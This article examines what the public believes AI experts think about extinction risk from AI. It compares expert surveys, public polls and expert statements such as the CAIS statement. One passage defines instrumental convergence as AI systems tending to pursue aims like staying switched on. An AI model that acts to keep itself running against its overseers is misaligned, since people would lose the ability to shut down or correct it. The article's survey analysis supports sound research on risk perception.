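# What the Public Thinks AI Experts Believe About Extinction Risk

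## Expert opinion, expert agreement and the public's picture of both

Extinction risk from AI is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction. Some surveys also include a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. AI researchers disagree about how large the risk is, and since 2023 survey teams have asked thousands of them about it. Pollsters have asked the public similar questions. There is far less research on what the public thinks AI researchers believe. Few people can judge the technical arguments, so many may rely on what they think experts believe.

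### Four quantities

Journalists and campaigners use four different quantities when they write about AI and extinction, and they often slide from one to another.

| Quantity | Who answers | A question that would measure it |
|---|---|---|
| An expert's probability | An expert | What chance do you give that AI causes human extinction? |
| Expert agreement | A defined group of experts | Do you accept this claim about extinction risk? |
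| The public's own belief | Members of the public | Do you accept this claim, or what chance do you give? |
| Perceived agreement | Members of the public | Out of 100 AI researchers, how many do you think accept this claim? |

An expert's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe is often called P(doom), and these estimates vary widely. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research in 2023, at effectively zero. Yampolskiy's figure is for an "existential catastrophe", a term that usually also covers permanent ruin short of extinction.

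Numbers like these do not measure agreement among experts. If ten experts each put the chance of extinction at 5%, their average is 5% and all ten accept that the risk is at least 1%. If one expert says 50% and the other nine say zero, the average is still 5%, but only one accepts that the risk is at least 1%. A headline that experts "put the risk at 5%" would fit both cases.

The public's own belief also looks different depending on the question. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,407 American adults in June 2023 and estimated that 59% of the population agreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. When the same respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, the median answer was 15%, the mean was 26%, and the most common answer was about 1%. None of these figures measures what Americans thought about AI experts.

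Perceived agreement is a second-order belief, meaning a belief about what other people believe. It can be accurate or inaccurate whatever a person's own view is. For example, someone who thinks AI could not cause extinction may still guess correctly how many researchers worry about it, while someone who is frightened may wrongly assume that nearly every researcher is too.

### The consensus gap

The consensus gap is the error in the public's picture of the experts:

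consensus gap = perceived agreement − expert agreement

Both terms are percentages, so the gap is in percentage points. In a hypothetical case where 60% of a group of experts accept a claim and the average member of the public guesses 40%, the gap is −20 points. A negative gap means that the public underestimates agreement, and a positive gap means that it overestimates agreement. The average gap can hide large individual errors. If expert agreement is 40%, and half the public guesses 10% while the other half guesses 70%, the average gap is zero although everybody is wrong by 30 points.

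The public's estimate of expert agreement can be subtracted from the actual figure only if both percentages concern the same claim, the same group of experts and the same date. The claim is the easiest to get wrong. An expert who gives extinction a 2% chance may well accept that preventing it should be a global priority, but will certainly reject the claim that it is likely. If a pollster asks the public how many experts think extinction is likely, and compares the answers with the share of experts who call preventing it a priority, the public will appear to greatly underestimate expert agreement even if every respondent guessed correctly.

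Respondents asked about "AI experts" have to imagine who those experts are. They may picture the head of a company or a professor from the television news, while the expert survey used for comparison covered researchers who had published conference papers. The dates of the surveys also matter more in AI than in slower fields. Field warns that rapid shifts in opinion may invalidate results only a few years old, and notes that the release of ChatGPT changed how researchers saw progress towards human-level AI.

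### The pause letter and the CAIS statement

That release came in late 2022, and by the following spring AI was front-page news. Two public documents, published within ten weeks of each other, then brought expert opinion about AI's dangers to a mass audience.

The earlier one was the pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and imposed by governments if the companies would not act. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. Other AI development could continue. The letter mentions the dangers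 of propaganda, the automation of jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and loss of control over civilisation, but the word "extinction" does not appear in the letter itself.

Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the open letter calling for a pause in consultation with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent AI researchers, and the heads of several non-profits. Everyone else first saw the letter when asked to sign, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which lists over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors among the signatories. The same page reports that some people maliciously added false names to the early list. The institute's page has shown 31,810 signatures, whereas *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) gives more than 50,000 in under two months. Four AI experts whose work the letter cited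 expressed concern about it, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

Struckman and Kupiec, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed 143 early signatories of the letter. They heard from 37 and spoke with 21 of them. Almost none had signed with much hope of an actual pause, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but signed anyway. In a shorter account for Communications of the ACM, Struckman and Kupiec add that signatories hoped to correct a distorted public understanding of AI as either an existential threat or a miraculous solution to everything. The study is small and was not peer reviewed, and about three-quarters of the people contacted did not take part, but it is enough to show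 that not every signatory can be counted as an expert who expects extinction.

The CAIS statement was much narrower. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released it on 30 May 2023, the same month that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google to speak freely about risk. In one 22-word sentence, the signatories say that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. They ask for no law, pause or other specific measure. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported more than 350 signatures from executives, researchers and engineers. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that the center kept the statement short so that experts who disagreed about the nature of the risks or about remedies could all sign. The center first showed it to a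 few well-known researchers, including Hinton, and it then reached the major AI companies, where some employees signed.

Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk, but Meta's leaders did not. The center confirmed signatories by email or personal contact, so false names are less likely than on the earlier letter calling for a pause in AI development.

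A short sentence that many people can sign is easy to read as a stronger claim than it makes. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) puts the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", a claim about the size of the danger, but the signatories had endorsed a claim about priorities. The release also mentions a poll in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future. That figure describes the public's own belief, but it appears a sentence away from a list of expert professions, so a hurried reader could easily attribute it to the experts. The signatories' individual views also range widely. Mattila reports in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that David Krueger, the computer scientist who proposed the idea of a one-sentence statement, considers extinction "more likely than not" unless governments change course, but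 someone who puts the chance at 1% could have signed the same sentence.

One purpose of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, according to its preamble, is to "create common knowledge" of the growing number of experts and public figures who take the most severe risks seriously. This aim concerns second-order beliefs, since common knowledge, in the technical sense, means that everyone knows a thing, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Hendrycks made the same point less formally when he told Roose of a "very common misconception", even among AI researchers, that only a handful of people held such fears. In the terms used above, he was asserting a negative consensus gap, but he offered no measurement of it, and at that point he was describing colleagues at least as much as the public.

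Neither the pause letter nor the CAIS statement shows what share of experts agree with it. A list of signatures counts the people who signed, but not those who saw the text and declined or never heard of it. Both documents are therefore expert statements, meaning claims or warnings that named experts sign or speak, rather than consensus messages, which tell people how many experts out of a defined group accept a claim. A warning from one expert is also an expert statement, however many people see it. Fortune (2026) reports that a post by Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, drew more than 100 million views within days, but the view count did not show how many of his colleagues agreed with him.

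Expert agreement has become a condition in policy demands. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute lists among its 2025 open letters, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and strong public support. It gives no figure for how broad the consensus must be.

### Why people reach for the climate example

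Climate change is the usual model for this problem. Researchers found that a very high share of climate scientists (97% is the familiar figure) accept that human activity is warming the planet, while polls found that the public guessed much lower. Telling people the number looked like a simple remedy. Field compares scepticism about AI safety with the climate scepticism that delayed policy, but cautions that undue alarm would also do harm. Applying the model to AI, however, requires evidence that AI experts agree on something and that the public underestimates how far they agree. Climate researchers had evidence on both points before they began testing messages. The claims also differ in kind, because climate scientists are explaining warming they can already observe, while extinction by AI is a forecast about an event without precedent, for which a careful expert may be able to offer only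 a probability.

### Who counts as an AI expert

AI experts are harder to identify than climate scientists, who are fairly easy to recognise from their publication records. Giancarlo Pasquini of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, said in Communications of the ACM's *What Do You Think About AI?* that "there's no definitive source of who is an AI expert". Pew defined experts as people whose work or research relates to AI, and drew 1,013 of them from the authors and presenters at AI-related conferences in 2023 and 2024. The definition included business, social and ethical specialists as well as engineers.

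Other researchers define expertise differently. People who publish machine-learning papers are convenient to survey because they are numerous and easy to find through conference proceedings, but they can be skilled at training models without having studied the arguments about extinction. AI safety researchers have studied those arguments, but many chose the field because they found them persuasive, so their agreement is partly a result of self-selection. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), for example, reports that everyone interviewed was at least somewhat convinced that AI poses an existential risk.

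Company staff may have seen systems that outsiders have not. Their salaries and shares also depend on how the public regards those systems. It is hard to say which way this pushes them, since talk of danger can both advertise a product's power and invite regulation. Forecasters are expert in prediction and need not have any background in machine learning. Researchers select them for their accuracy on past questions, most of which had answers within a few years.

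Expert opinion on AI risk varies with who is counted as an expert. In Field's survey of 111 people, safety researchers rejected the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated far more firmly than academics or industry staff did, although only about ten safety researchers took part. Rethink Priorities ran into the same difficulty when it compared its poll with expert estimates. Individual estimates ranged from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to over 90% for the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, so whether the public agreed with the experts depended on which expert was used for comparison.

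The organisers of the CAIS statement divided its signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". They put Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in the first group and Sam Altman of OpenAI in the second. All three run AI companies, and a newspaper reader would probably call all three AI experts.

When a commentator claims that the public underestimates or overestimates how worried the experts are, the support for that claim depends on what pollsters asked the public. If respondents only gave their own view of AI, or said whether they trust scientists, the claim about perceived agreement is an inference, however plausible. If they did estimate what experts think, the support also depends on which experts they had in mind, which claim about AI they were estimating agreement with, and whether anyone had asked those experts about that claim at around the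 same time.

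## How far AI researchers agree about extinction risk

Since 2023, several teams have published figures on how seriously AI researchers take extinction and other catastrophic risks. The figures range from 3% to 78%, mostly because the teams asked different questions, although they also invited different people and had very different response rates.

### The AI Impacts survey of 2023

AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project, surveyed authors from leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.), published in October 2025, gives the peer-reviewed results of the 2022 and 2023 rounds. For the 2023 round, AI Impacts wrote to researchers who had published in the previous year at one of six leading conferences and journals. A total of 2,778 people took part between 5 and 24 October, a response rate of 15%, and 95% of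 them finished the survey.

Nearly every respondent answered two questions that mentioned extinction. In one, they assumed that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other was a direct question about extinction, in one of three randomly assigned wordings.

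| What respondents gave a probability for (October 2023) | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming machines surpass humans at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| "Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment through "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 51% |
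| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2% across 1,321 answers to the general wording of the question. A minority of very high answers pulled the mean far above the median.

The wording about loss of control drew the highest answers, which is odd, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, and extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Different people answered the two wordings, so nobody contradicted themselves, and the two groups' answers were closer than their medians. Among those asked about loss of control, 51% gave an answer of at least 10%, compared with 47% in the other group, a gap that chance alone could produce. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, a shift of a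 few percentage points can move the median from 5% to 10% when about half the group answers 10% or more.

Most of these respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, yet 48% of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, when ChatGPT and the CAIS statement made headlines, the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean estimate fell from 14% to 9%. The median estimate was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

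Grace and colleagues also asked 671 respondents how much people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research. Of these, 11% answered "almost entirely" and 44% answered "to a large extent". Therefore, many researchers who see a real chance of disaster probably also think that other people worry for the wrong reasons.

### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to a Czech news report, Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the 1,489 answers on extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment had a median of 10% and a mean of 18%. The report puts the survey's response rate at about a tenth.

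Although the median doubled in fourteen months, the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18%, and a small shift in the answers near the middle could again account for the higher median. The two surveys' figures may also not be comparable. The 1,489 answers amount to 94% of respondents, whereas in 2023 AI Impacts asked only about half of respondents the question in its general wording. Either the team changed the design or the Smartmania figures combine several wordings, one of which already had a median of 10% in 2023. The new figures are compatible with a modest rise in concern but are not enough to establish one.

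### The University College London survey

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower number. The University College London team collected the names of people who had posted AI papers on a large preprint site between January 2020 and February 2024. This pool was broader than AI Impacts' because it included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. The team emailed 99,516 people, ran the survey from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses.

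When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3,718 respondents answered in their own words. The researchers sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three per answer. Existential risk appeared in 3.4% of answers. The most common categories were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%).

The 3.4% is low, but not as low as it first looks, because no single worry came anywhere near a majority. It also depends on how the researchers drew their categories. They separately counted "alignment and control", the worry that AI will not follow human values or stay under human control, at 4.0%, "advanced AI" at 2.0% and "disempowerment" at 1.0%. Together with the 3.4%, these add up to 10.4%, about the same as malicious use. Some answers fell under more than one category, so the true share of people is probably lower, and not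 everyone who worries about control has extinction in mind. Still, 3% is too low an estimate of the share of researchers with any worry of this kind.

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts all 7,595 surveys that were started. Only 5,318 people, or 5.3% of those invited, completed the survey, and the analysis uses 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of invitations. AI Impacts received completed surveys from about 14% of the people it contacted in 2023, more than twice the 5.3% completion rate here.

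Of the same respondents, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and only 9% thought that the risks are greater. Researchers' chief worries varied with their views on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Among those who considered AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not.

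### Surveys about concern and general attitudes

In a survey published in 2025, Field asked 111 experts whether they agreed with general statements, instead of asking them for probabilities. He had emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. The share who agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" is 78% in the abstract but 77% in the table of results. Yet 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. These shares add up to more than 100%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements.

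A researcher can consistently think both that colleagues should take a danger seriously and that the most outspoken people exaggerate it. Field's statements also concern "catastrophic risks", a wider category than extinction, and his 78% figure is about professional responsibility.

Respondents who knew less about AI safety research tended to worry less. 63% had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Field suggests that unfamiliarity explains part of the scepticism. The causation may also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

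Two larger surveys compare scientists with the public but measure attitudes to AI in general. Bao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and sorted them by how they perceived risks and benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 40.9% of these scientists were ambivalent, seeing both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. Only 20.6% of the scientists and 4.4% of the public were clearly positive. The Pew Research Center's survey of 1,013 experts, published in April 2025, also found them more optimistic than the American public, although both groups wanted more regulation. Neither result can be used to calculate a consensus gap on extinction, because an expert who sees high risks may be thinking of fraud or job losses.

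Interviews give more detail, though from far fewer people. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers from universities and the largest AI companies. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees disagreed about when it might happen and how to govern it, and the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers about explosive growth.

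### How 3% and 78% can both be right

These are the four figures that a newspaper reader is most likely to meet, with the question behind each.

| Type of question | Survey and date | What respondents answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top worry | O’Donovan and colleagues, June–July 2024 | The one thing about AI that most worries them | 3% named existential risk |
| Median probability | Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | The chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% was the middle answer |
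| Probability above a threshold | Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | The chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome | About 40% (38% to 51%, by wording) gave at least 10% |
| Whether concern is warranted | Field, published 2025 | Whether AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 78% agreed |

One researcher could answer all four questions without changing her mind. Suppose she thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction this century and is almost certain to flood the next election with false videos. When asked for her greatest worry, she writes "misinformation", so she is not among the 3%. Her 10% estimate is above the median and puts her among the roughly 40% who reach the threshold. She also agrees that researchers should be concerned, as most people would if they thought extinction was that likely.

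Three of the figures are shares of researchers, but the 5% is the median probability that researchers gave for extinction. A journalist who writes that "5% of AI researchers expect extinction" has mistaken that probability for a share of researchers. The size of the consensus gap depends on which of the three shares is the benchmark. A member of the public who guesses that 40% of AI researchers are worried about extinction would be overestimating if "worried" means that extinction is their greatest worry, but about right if it means giving extinction at least a 10% chance.

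In October 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, while 38% gave it at least 10%. By choosing between these thresholds, a campaigner can report a majority and a sceptic a minority from the same answers.

### Who answers the surveys

Critics of the AI Impacts surveys argue that people who fear AI are more likely to fill in a long questionnaire about its future. Self-selection can matter a great deal. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* put almost the same question to people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard. Before the event, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. The paper lists other possible causes of the difference, including a change to the wording and the more than two years between the surveys.

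Grace replied to this charge in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. Her team wrote to every author it could reach, paid respondents, and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most recipients would not have known that extinction would come up. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about these impacts "a little" or "very little", the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was still 5%.

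That last check is good evidence that people who were already very worried about AI did not produce the median, but it is weaker support for the other figures. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave extremely bad outcomes a higher probability. If such people were more likely to answer the survey, they could have raised the mean and the share of respondents giving at least 10%. Grace thinks safety researchers probably were more likely to answer, but she expects the effect to be small because there are few of them. The check also cannot show what the roughly 85% who never answered think, although Grace found no sign that many stayed away because of their opinions.

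Selection may also bias survey results in other directions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that expert surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. In the 2023 survey, people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates responded less often than average and gave higher estimates of the risk, so the results would have been higher if more of them had responded.

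The London survey has the same problem, as its team acknowledges. AI Impacts notes that the team had a lower response rate, reported no attempt to measure non-response bias, and excluded 20% of completed surveys. The exclusion is less suspicious than it sounds, because the team used only surveys whose respondents had ticked a consent form. But the team offered no payment and did not compare respondents with non-respondents, so the survey's larger sample size does not make it more representative.

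### What the questions mean

Another objection is that "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" is ambiguous. It could mean the survivors of a war living under machine rule, or a comfortable population that no longer makes any important decisions. Respondents who pictured the second may have given it a much higher probability than they would give to everybody dying. Grace and colleagues reply that four different questions produced similar answers, including one about "extremely bad" outcomes that gave human extinction as its only example. This shows that the results are fairly stable, but all four questions allow for outcomes in which humanity survives, and AI Impacts has no figure for extinction alone.

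According to Grace and colleagues, Karger and colleagues asked about extinction by itself in 2022. The AI experts in their study gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with a confidence interval from 0.49% to 10%. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, gave 0.38%. The group of AI experts was small, as the wide interval suggests. In late spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute instead asked its panels about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. Respondents can picture that event more precisely than extinction, but more than 7 billion people could survive it.

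Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the framing of the extinction questions. It links them to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good it can and has increasingly treated AI as an existential threat. Critics of that movement say that speculation about the far future draws attention away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. O’Donovan and colleagues likewise say that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund funded this research. Grace replies that her team had little reason to please anyone because money for such surveys was easy to find, and that it spent much of the money on paying respondents to reduce bias.

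The order of the questions matters as well as their wording. If a questionnaire dwells on extinction, respondents may start to treat it as a real possibility. However, half of the 2023 respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction. An open question like the one in London avoids suggesting an answer, but it cannot show how seriously people take a danger that comes second on their list.

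### Guesses and expertise

The deepest disagreement is about whether anyone should ask AI researchers for such probabilities. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treats its respondents as if they had special knowledge of the future. They also think that asking for a single probability hides the uncertainty and variety of opinion within the field.

Grace and colleagues concede much of this. Their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and some of the answers are hard to reconcile. When the team asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When it asked the nearly equivalent question about every occupation, the date was 69 years later, in 2116. Karger and colleagues found an even larger effect among college graduates, whose estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost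 a million depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were far lower when the question included the odds of other rare events as examples. Training in AI may protect researchers from some of this effect, but not necessarily all of it.

Grace gives two reasons for surveying AI researchers even though their answers are rough guesses. First, people have often said that nobody who works in AI takes the danger seriously. If that were true, the public could reasonably relax, but even rough guesses are enough to disprove it. Second, governments have to act on some guess about the future, and the guesses of thousands of informed people are better than the unstated guess of whichever official makes the decision.

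Her first reason is stronger than critics allow. A survey can find out what experts believe even if those beliefs are inaccurate. If half of them give extinction at least a 10% chance, the public would be mistaken to think that almost none do, even if the true chance is one in a million. The sensitivity to wording is a more serious problem, because an estimate that changes with the phrasing may not reflect a settled belief. It is therefore safest to report the share of experts above a threshold as a range, such as 38% to 51%. A poll in which the public's estimate of that share falls ten points outside the range has not necessarily found a misperception.

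### Claims with wide agreement, and claims without it

Researchers agree most readily that the risks deserve attention. In October 2023, 70% of respondents to the AI Impacts survey thought society should give safety research higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. Only 17% of Field's experts agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. Stuart Russell has warned that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54% of AI Impacts respondents rated this problem "very important" or higher, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

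Researchers agree less when a claim includes a probability. They split almost evenly over whether the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment is at least 10%. In a 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues, 36% of 327 computational linguists agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. That survey predates ChatGPT and covered only one branch of the field.

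The AI researchers surveyed here typically put the risk of extinction between 5% and 10%, so most expect humanity to avoid it. But they don't agree that the risk is negligible, since a majority put it at 5% or more in both 2022 and 2023.

All the probabilities from large surveys of AI researchers date from December 2024 or earlier, before the AI systems of 2026. Opinion on the pace of development may have shifted since then. In October 2023, 35% of surveyed researchers said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% preferred faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. The surveys' questions are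 too different to measure any change, and researchers may want to slow down for reasons unrelated to extinction.

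## What the public thinks AI experts believe

A survey could measure perceived agreement with a single question, such as "Out of 100 AI researchers, how many do you think give human extinction from AI at least a 10% chance?" No major poll seems to have asked the public this or any other question about what share of AI experts expect or fear a catastrophe, though a smaller, little-noticed survey may have. Anyone who claims that the public underestimates or overestimates expert concern about extinction is therefore inferring this from polls about something else.

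### Questions that came close

*What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of Americans by Public First, a London research firm, on subjects from AI tutors and deepfakes to China and human extinction. None of the results concerns what experts believe about extinction risk. The closest is that 44% of Americans had not known that many leading AI laboratories were trying to build a superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than any human. These people probably knew little about researchers' arguments over whether a superintelligence would be safe. But a respondent could know what the laboratories were trying to build without knowing how many researchers feared the result.

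Academic work has a similar gap. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* calls public understanding of the risk "an emerging area of study" in its introduction. The earlier work it cites there consists of surveys of researchers' own views and polls of the public and university students on theirs.

At least one research team has measured perceived scientific agreement about AI, though on a more optimistic claim. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which people read messages about scientific agreement on AI that benefits society. The messages raised perceived consensus, which in turn raised support for AI research. So people can answer such questions about AI, and information can change their answers. But these answers don't show what people think experts believe about extinction, because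 many AI researchers are optimistic overall and still see a real chance of disaster. Someone could correctly believe that researchers agree on AI's benefits and have no view about how many of them fear a disaster.

### What Americans thought other Americans believed

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 respondents to estimate what proportion of the US population thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within the next ten years. Respondents chose from bands, and the lowest, 0–10%, was the most popular. The team estimated that 64% of the population would have picked a figure between 0% and 20%. It then fitted a smooth curve to the answers, which gave a mean guess of 18% and a median of 13%.

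Based on the same respondents' own views, an estimated 9% of the population thought extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely. Americans' mean guess of how many others shared this fear was therefore nine percentage points too high, and their median guess was four points too high.

Rethink Priorities had asked the question partly to find out whether people were hiding their own opinions. Someone might play down a fear of extinction to avoid appearing unhinged, or exaggerate it to avoid appearing naive, but would have less reason to misreport what other people think. On this reading, the guess of 18% would suggest that more than 9% privately held the belief. But people may also overestimate each other's fears, or may have struggled with an unfamiliar question. Rethink Priorities could not tell which explanation was right.

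Careless guessing could produce the whole difference. Suppose that a fraction *f* of respondents have no idea and pick a number at random between 0 and 100, so that their guesses average 50, while everyone else knows the true share *t*. The mean guess is then

mean guess = (1 − *f*) × *t* + *f* × 50

When the true share is 9%, the mean guess reaches 18% if about 22% of respondents guess at random (*f* ≈ 0.22). The public would then appear to overestimate its own fear by nine points, even though nobody's beliefs were biased in either direction. Real respondents are not so neatly divided, but any noisy guessing has a similar effect, because when the true share is close to zero, people have far more room to guess too high than too low.

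The same effect would distort a poll about experts. If a fifth of respondents again guessed at random, the mean guess would be about 13% for a claim that 3% of researchers accept, and about 72% for a claim that 78% accept. The public would seem to overestimate agreement with the first claim and underestimate agreement with the second. Pollsters who find a moderate consensus gap in either direction will need to rule this out, for example by letting respondents say that they do not know.

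The April 2023 question did not directly measure perceived agreement among experts, because respondents were guessing what their fellow citizens thought. The pause letter had appeared only a few weeks earlier. One newspaper reader could reasonably have concluded that many AI researchers were alarmed but few other people were, and another that the letter came from a few eccentrics while ordinary people worried about robots. Both might have answered "10%" about the US population but given very different answers about AI researchers. There is also no expert figure to compare with the 18%, since the large surveys of researchers did not ask whether extinction within ten years was "moderately likely".

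### What experts think other experts believe

Dan Hendrycks complained that even AI researchers underestimated how many people feared extinction, which is an error experts make about each other. Such errors are easier to study than the public's errors about experts, because a single survey of experts can collect both their guesses and their actual views.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports a similar test on a different subject. A digital mind is, roughly, a computer system with experiences of its own. The researchers asked experts what proportion of citizens would believe in digital minds ten years after the first one existed. They then asked each expert to guess the median answer of the others in the same group.

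| Group | Mean or typical guess about peers | Peers' actual median | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy experts | 53.9% | 57.5% | −3.6 points |
| Philosophy, science and social science experts | 61.7% | 66% | −4.3 points |
| Forecasting experts | 57.5% | 64% | −6.5 points |
| Digital minds researchers | 46.6% | 55% | −8.4 points |

All four groups guessed too low, although chance could explain any one of the errors. The specialists in digital minds made the largest error, so their expertise did not obviously help them guess their colleagues' opinions on the subject.

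These results fit Hendrycks's remark only loosely. The experts were guessing other experts' forecasts of public opinion, which have little to do with anyone's fear of extinction, and their errors of four to eight points were far smaller than the misconception he described. The true answers were also near the middle of the scale, so a guess of "about half" would have been close. If experts misjudge their peers even slightly, the public could well misjudge experts by more, but the study cannot show in which direction.

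### The public's own beliefs about extinction

Polls of what people themselves believe are far more common. Several pollsters asked Americans about extinction from AI in the spring of 2023. In October 2025, YouGov surveyed 1,770 adults for Yahoo News, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Another wave of polls followed in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and several further warnings came from inside AI companies. Public First questioned 2,064 adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports the results. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed on 30 September. In October, Ipsos polled Americans for ABC News and The Washington Post, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports the results.

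| Poll of Americans | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, spring 2023, reported by Rethink Priorities | How likely AI is to cause human extinction, with no time limit | 44% very or somewhat likely |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | How likely this is within 50 years | 22% at least moderately likely |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | How likely this is within 10 years | 9% at least moderately likely |
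| Rethink Priorities, June 2023 | The chance of this by 2100, as a percentage | Median 15%, mean 26%, commonest answer about 1% |
| Dupont and colleagues, May 2024 | The chance that a superintelligence causes human extinction within 100 years | 22% put it above 10% |
| Yahoo News and YouGov, October 2025, reported by SmarterArticles | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% very or somewhat likely |
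| Politico and Public First, September 2026, reported by The Blaze | How great the risk is that AI destroys humanity | 63% at least a moderate risk |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
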